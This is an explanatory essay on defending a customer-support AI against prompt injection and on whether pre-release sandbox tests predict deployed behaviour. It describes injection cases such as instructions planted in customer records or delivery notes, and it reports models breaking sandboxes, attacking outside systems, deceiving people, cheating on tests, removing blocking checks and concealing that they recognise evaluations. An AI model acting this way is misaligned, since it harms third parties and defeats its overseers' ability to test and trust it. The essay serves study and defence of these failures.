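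Newer models are considerably more resistant to prompt injection. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes benchmark results in which attackers had a 2.0% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts against Claude Opus 5, compared with 16.5% against Muse Spark, the best model from another developer. According to The Decoder, attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. Anthropic says its later model, Mythos 5.1, is its most robust yet on the external benchmark.

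Better benchmark results do not show whether a particular product is safe. Reco, a security vendor, tested Claude Fable 5 in a Salesforce customer-service system by planting an instruction in a customer record. The model had standing instructions to treat such records only as data, but it followed the planted instruction and ran a query that looked up an unrelated company's deals.

### Defences at the receiving end

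OWASP's 2026 edition advises developers to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to make sure the surrounding system stays safe when the model is fooled. The results for Opus 5 give reason to doubt the first half of this advice, since better training has clearly reduced successful attacks. Willison replies to such arguments that in security "99% is a failing grade", because an attacker will look for the remaining 1%. The appliance company can do both by choosing a resistant model and limiting what each downstream system will accept from it.

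OWASP recommends treating the model like any other user, so that its output gets the same checks as text typed by a stranger. Before displaying a reply, the chat page can convert the characters that mark code or links into ordinary visible characters. The browser then shows the image link as text instead of requesting the image. The company loses formatted replies and clickable links, although it could allow links to its own shop. For a database, the company can write the query in advance and let the model supply only values, such as an order number.

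These methods do not depend on recognising an attack, so rewording the attack does not defeat them. However, they protect only the places where they are applied. Microsoft's browser rule did not protect Teams, and a reply that is safe on the chat page may become active again in an email or a spreadsheet.

The refund tool can validate the form of each request by requiring an existing order number and an amount no greater than the price paid. This would stop the $900 refund on a $60 kettle, but not a $60 refund for a kettle that arrived in perfect condition, because that fraudulent request has the same form as an honest one. The payment system would need other evidence to catch it, such as a returned parcel.

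**Restricting privileges.** The assistant could not have put another customer's email address in the link if the order database had given it only the current customer's records. OWASP recommends that the downstream system enforce such limits and check every request itself, rather than let the model decide what is allowed. In Red Hat's experiment, separating the tools from the agent's keys stopped every attempt at credential theft. But permissions that are too narrow block legitimate work, as Davidovich and colleagues found with their coding agents. For example, a support assistant that can see only the current customer's orders may be unable to help with an order placed by that customer's partner.

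In *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Willison describes leaks as possible whenever a system combines private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out. A support assistant needs the first two to do its job, so the company has to restrict the third. That restriction addresses only leaks, and an assistant with no way to send data to an attacker could still pay a fraudulent refund.

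**Requiring approval.** The company can require a person to confirm any action that is hard to reverse, such as a large refund. Zhao and colleagues tested a defence of this kind. A filter first looked for known signs of injection in the model's input. Fixed rules then allowed each tool call, blocked it or sent it to a person. Attacks on an agent using GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 27.2% of cases without the defence and in none with it. On ordinary tasks, the rules sent eight of 899 tool calls for review and blocked one.

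That is little disruption for complete protection, but both figures make the defence look better than it is. Zhao and colleagues wrote seven of the rules for the resources that their own attacks targeted, and they tested the defence with only one model. Many tools in the ordinary tasks fell outside those seven rules. A company with more sensitive systems would need more rules and would probably interrupt its staff more often. Frequent requests also make people less careful, as Anthropic found with Claude Code.

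The approval screen can repeat the model's false statements. If it shows the employee the assistant's note about a supervisor, the employee is judging the attacker's text. The screen should instead take the price, the refund history and any real approval directly from the company's databases. Actions exempted from approval need the same scrutiny, even if they seem harmless. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email a user's own inbox without approval, and Willison reports that opening those messages could load outside images and leak links to the user's files.

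**Tracking where data came from.** The harness can label each piece of text with its source and apply stricter rules to anything an outsider wrote. In the kettle example, it would mark the delivery note as untrusted as soon as the lookup tool returned it. The model's next output might depend on that note, so the harness would mark the output as untrusted too. The payment system would then hold the refund for a person to review, even if no one had recognised the hidden instructions.

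The main objection is that the label spreads. Almost everything a support assistant reads comes from customers, so nearly every refund would have to wait for approval. Finer labels would help if the refund amount came straight from the order database, but once a model has read several texts together, the harness cannot easily trace which of them influenced a given word. Zhao and colleagues' rules used a label of this kind along with other information, so their results do not show how much protection the label gave by itself.

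Mistakes about which sources to trust can also defeat tracking. Anthropic designed Claude's page-reading tool to open only addresses that came from the user or from a search, which prevented the model from inventing an address with private data in it. But the tool also opened links found in pages it had already opened, and an attacker could write those pages. Anthropic made the rule stricter to fix this, but the tool can no longer follow links from one page to the next.

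**Screening the input.** Developers often add defences on the input side as well, with mixed results. On a set of especially successful attacks, Nguyen and colleagues found that separate screening models reduced the success rate only from 58.2% to about 44%. Stronger warnings in the agent's instructions reduced it to 14.3%, but made some models less useful for ordinary work. Rashidi (2026) calculated in a smaller study, *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, that cleaning only the first tool result would have caught 67% of the successful injections. An attacker who knew about that defence could place the instructions in a later result, so the appliance company would have to clean every delivery note, email and web page that its assistant reads.

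## Whether sandbox results predict behaviour in service

Suppose the appliance company fixes the flaws its testers found, reruns every attack and sees them all fail. How well that result predicts the model's behaviour with real customers depends partly on what the test measured. A model that breaks into a practice server has the skill to break into a similar real one, whatever instructions it gets later. But how often a model attacks something outside its scope can change with its prompt, tools and safeguards.

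### Differences between the test and the product

The models that attacked Hugging Face ran without the classifiers, system prompts (standing instructions) and automatic review of tool calls that OpenAI uses in its products. After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation that measures how often a model compromises infrastructure outside the scope of an ExploitGym task. In preliminary experiments, this rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with a production harness and system prompt instead of the short, generic prompts that OpenAI uses to evaluate research models.

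If a model attacked outside infrastructure in 20% of research runs, a hundredfold drop would reduce that to one run in 500. But OpenAI gives neither the actual rates nor the number of runs, and it doesn't separate the effect of the harness from that of the system prompt. Its report names the ChatGPT harness in one passage and the harness of Codex, its programming agent, in another. The result suggests that the July tests overstated how often OpenAI's products would behave this way, but it doesn't reliably show by how much. It also doesn't show how well the system prompt would withstand prompt injection.

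A test can also make a system look safer than it is. *RT-Safe* (2026) tested agents in a simulated physical environment that either paused while the model was thinking or kept moving. The agents completed more than 90% of their tasks in both conditions, but the share completed safely fell from 19.8% to 0.7% when the simulation no longer paused. The prompts also differed slightly, so timing may not explain the whole drop. The support assistant could have a similar problem if a customer cancels an order between the lookup and the refund, and a test would miss it if the orders in the stand-in never changed.

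The product keeps changing after release. A manager might let the assistant edit delivery addresses, which no earlier test covered. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) measured 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT. For the typical kind, the rate varied more during one model's time in service than between one model and the next. Updates to the system prompt may explain some of that variation, and a test before release cannot cover updates made afterwards.

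### Anthropic's replication of its incidents

To test whether its newer models would repeat the summer's attacks, Anthropic rebuilt parts of the incidents in simulation. One scenario was a capture-the-flag exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope, on a simulated internet. Another model acted as an automated auditor, creating the environment and trying to draw out bad behaviour. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model took an action such as planting a malicious package, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. A second scenario used coding and data tasks that a model could complete only by probing or breaking its sandbox.

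| Model | Severely harmful action in the security exercise | Attempted escape in the coding tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The first column comes from 150 runs. Sonnet 4.6 did far better than Mythos 5 in the security exercise and worse in the coding tasks, so a result in one simulation may not even predict the result in another.

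Anthropic doubts that these rates carry over to real use. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated. A model that would behave well on the real internet could do the same in a simulation. The auditor was also trying to provoke harmful behaviour, and nobody knows how often real users create the same conditions, such as an impossible task with unclear limits.

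However, Mythos 5 had also said that it was in a simulation while it was attacking real companies. If a model behaves well only when it thinks its surroundings are real, its safety depends on its ability to tell real surroundings from simulated ones. Training may have made Mythos 5 more likely to get this wrong. Some of its training tasks used fake websites and had no working solution, and in about 0.025% of its training episodes it excused reckless or dishonest actions on the grounds that nothing was real. Anthropic suspects that such training inclines models to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure.

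Replaying the real transcripts avoids part of this problem, because the evidence in them came from real systems. Anthropic gave newer models the Mythos 5 transcript up to the point where Mythos 5 committed to its attack. Opus 5 always declined to take the next step, while Mythos 5.1 declined about 85% of the time and Mythos 5 about 23%. But Opus 5 almost always continued the internal research model's attack. Each model took only one turn and started from another model's earlier actions, which may have influenced it.

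In the replays, Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when Anthropic inserted a reminder of the permitted scope immediately before the model's next action, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. A test that lasts a few turns could therefore overstate how well a model will follow the same instruction in a run that lasts all day.

Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed how serious the problem was, and they had never included a security exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and could not be solved within its scope. The company had also trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with extra tasks that rewarded the model for accepting a legitimate obstacle. The version without those tasks scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic chose that version because employees found it more usable.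 It now considers the choice a mistake that probably contributed to the model's misalignment.

When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents, although those had involved other models with their safeguards off.

### Tests that models recognise

Models can often tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), 12 models read 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and answered questions about where each came from. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three closed model families the newest model scored highest.

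These scores are meant as an upper limit, because a model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it while working. They also depend on the models having answered honestly, which Li and colleagues did not test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which reports eight experiments on 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured.

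Models seldom say so when they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, cites UK AISI's testing of Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed that it knew in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified fewer tests (72%) and disclosed more often (11%). An auditor who searches transcripts for such disclosures will therefore miss most cases in which a model recognises a test.

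Recognising a test can make a model behave better or worse. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports a November study in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the results with similar cases from real Codex use. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models wrote that they were being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test runs and 4.6% to 23.5% of the real cases.

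The models' beliefs about what the test measured seem to have mattered more than whether they noticed they were being tested. Models that correctly guessed it was about respecting warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time, while those that thought it tested resistance to prompt injection succeeded only 22.8% of the time, perhaps because they treated the warnings as an attack. The test and real cases were only roughly matched, so differences between the tasks may explain some of the gap.

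Other evidence points the opposite way. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that gave models a task designed to tempt them to cheat. Telling the model, in one added line, that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but barely changed Fable 5.1's, which went from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task that happened to have an exploitable flaw, so its low rates on tasks built as traps may understate its tendency to cheat. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

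*SayDo* (2026), which tested models that control robots, shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of suspecting a test. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of the others. Suspicion may have made it more careful, or the most obviously dangerous tasks may have both raised suspicion and been easier to refuse. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was in a simulated test where refusing might be correct, but still took the dangerous action.

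Making the scenario more realistic may not stop a model from recognising a test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness in open-weights models depended on whether the task was plausible, not on how realistic the scenario was. The appliance company might therefore gain more from believable customer requests than from a more detailed fake company. Apollo Research (2026) wants outside evaluators to have access to models' internal activity, so that they can look for signs that a model recognises a test without writing it down, and alter that activity to see whether behaviour changes. A company that rents its model cannot do this, because it doesn't have the weights.

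### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tried to avoid recognisable tests by using real conversations. They removed identifying details from past ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. GPT-5.2, asked to classify transcripts, labelled at least 98.9% of runs from every kind of traditional test as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. It labelled replayed conversations as tests at a rate within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones.

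The replays gave useful but uneven forecasts. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half between models, the forecasts had the direction right 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, however, they were no more accurate overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. The worst forecast was for how often a model used the browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay software and the production system.

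Agents are harder to replay because their tools act on other systems, and letting an unreleased model use those systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. In a further experiment with Codex, another model imitated the tools' replies, with access to the original conversation, a copy of the code, past tool replies and read-only network services. A judge model asked to pick the real run from a pair chose the imitation 49.5% of the time, close to chance. When the imitating model lacked those resources, the judge chose the imitation only 11.6% of the time.

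The appliance company could replay chats from an older assistant in the same way, though it would have to remove customers' details first. It would learn how the new assistant treats ordinary customers. The chats probably contain few attacks, so the company would still need its testers.

### What 3,000 clean runs can show

Even a perfectly realistic test can miss a rare failure. The limit worked out earlier for failed escape attempts has a general form. If each run fails independently with probability *p*, the 95% upper limit after *n* clean runs is the value of *p* that makes such a result only 5% likely:

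(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The table applies the rule to a service that handles a million requests a day.

| Runs without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day at that limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

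After 3,000 runs without a failure, the true failure rate might be zero, but the company could not rule out 1,000 failures a day. Whether that is tolerable depends on the type of failure, since 1,000 leaked addresses would be a serious breach but 1,000 clumsy replies only a nuisance.

The runs also have to be independent samples of the requests the service will receive. If the testers use 30 prompts 100 times each, they have 3,000 runs but only 30 situations. A flaw that depends on the situation could affect almost 10% of situations and still have a 5% chance of going unnoticed. Even a large number of runs can miss very rare failures. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing it at least once is about 10%.

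Attackers break the assumption altogether, because they choose their requests. Suppose a certain phrase in a delivery note always makes the assistant overpay, and occurs by accident in one request in 10 million. At a million requests a day, ordinary customers would trigger the flaw about once every ten days. A criminal who discovers the phrase can use it hundreds of times a day and share it with others. The failure rate then depends on how often criminals use the phrase, even though the assistant hasn't changed.

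An attacker can also keep trying and learn from the attempts that fail, so a low success rate per attempt offers limited protection.

Testers can search for failures as an attacker would. OpenAI gives auditing agents a lot of computing power to do this. Infobae reports that the agents found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and trying to leave an isolated environment to recover lost data. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2026 that the results depend on the auditors' access and resources and don't show how often such problems occur in real use.

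### Releasing a model in stages

Because no test before release can settle these questions, a company can first give the new assistant to a small share of its customers. If the assistant handled 1% of a million daily requests, a failure rate of one in 1,000 would cause about ten failures a day instead of 1,000. The company could withdraw the assistant before most customers had used it. This limited release also provides better evidence than the sandbox because the requests, permissions and downstream systems are real.

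Ten days without a failure at this stage would mean 100,000 clean requests, which lowers the upper limit on the failure rate to three in 100,000, or 30 failures a day at full scale. This limit covers only failures that somebody notices, so if the company's monitors catch one failure in ten, the limit on all failures is ten times as high, or about 300 a day.

AI developers often have their own staff use a model first. OpenAI found misaligned actions when it used a long-running model internally. Anthropic now applies after-the-fact monitoring to nearly all internal use of agents. Internal use avoids putting customers at risk, but it exposes the developer's own code and credentials, often to its most capable model. Employees are also unlikely to attack the system as persistently as criminals would.

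Monitoring has to continue after the full release. Williams and colleagues repeat their measurements on real traffic and compare the results with their forecasts, which can reveal a bad forecast or a change in behaviour. Their audit of GPT-5.4 in service found no new kind of misbehaviour, but it was designed to detect only kinds that occurred in at least about 0.003% of conversations. A rarer kind could still occur almost 30 times in a million conversations.

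A staged release does little against an attacker who waits. Someone who finds a flaw while 1% of customers have the assistant gains more by saving it for the full release, so a first stage without incidents doesn't show that nobody has found one. Withdrawing the assistant also can't undo some harm, such as a leaked address. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't withdraw the model at all, because people keep the copies they have downloaded.
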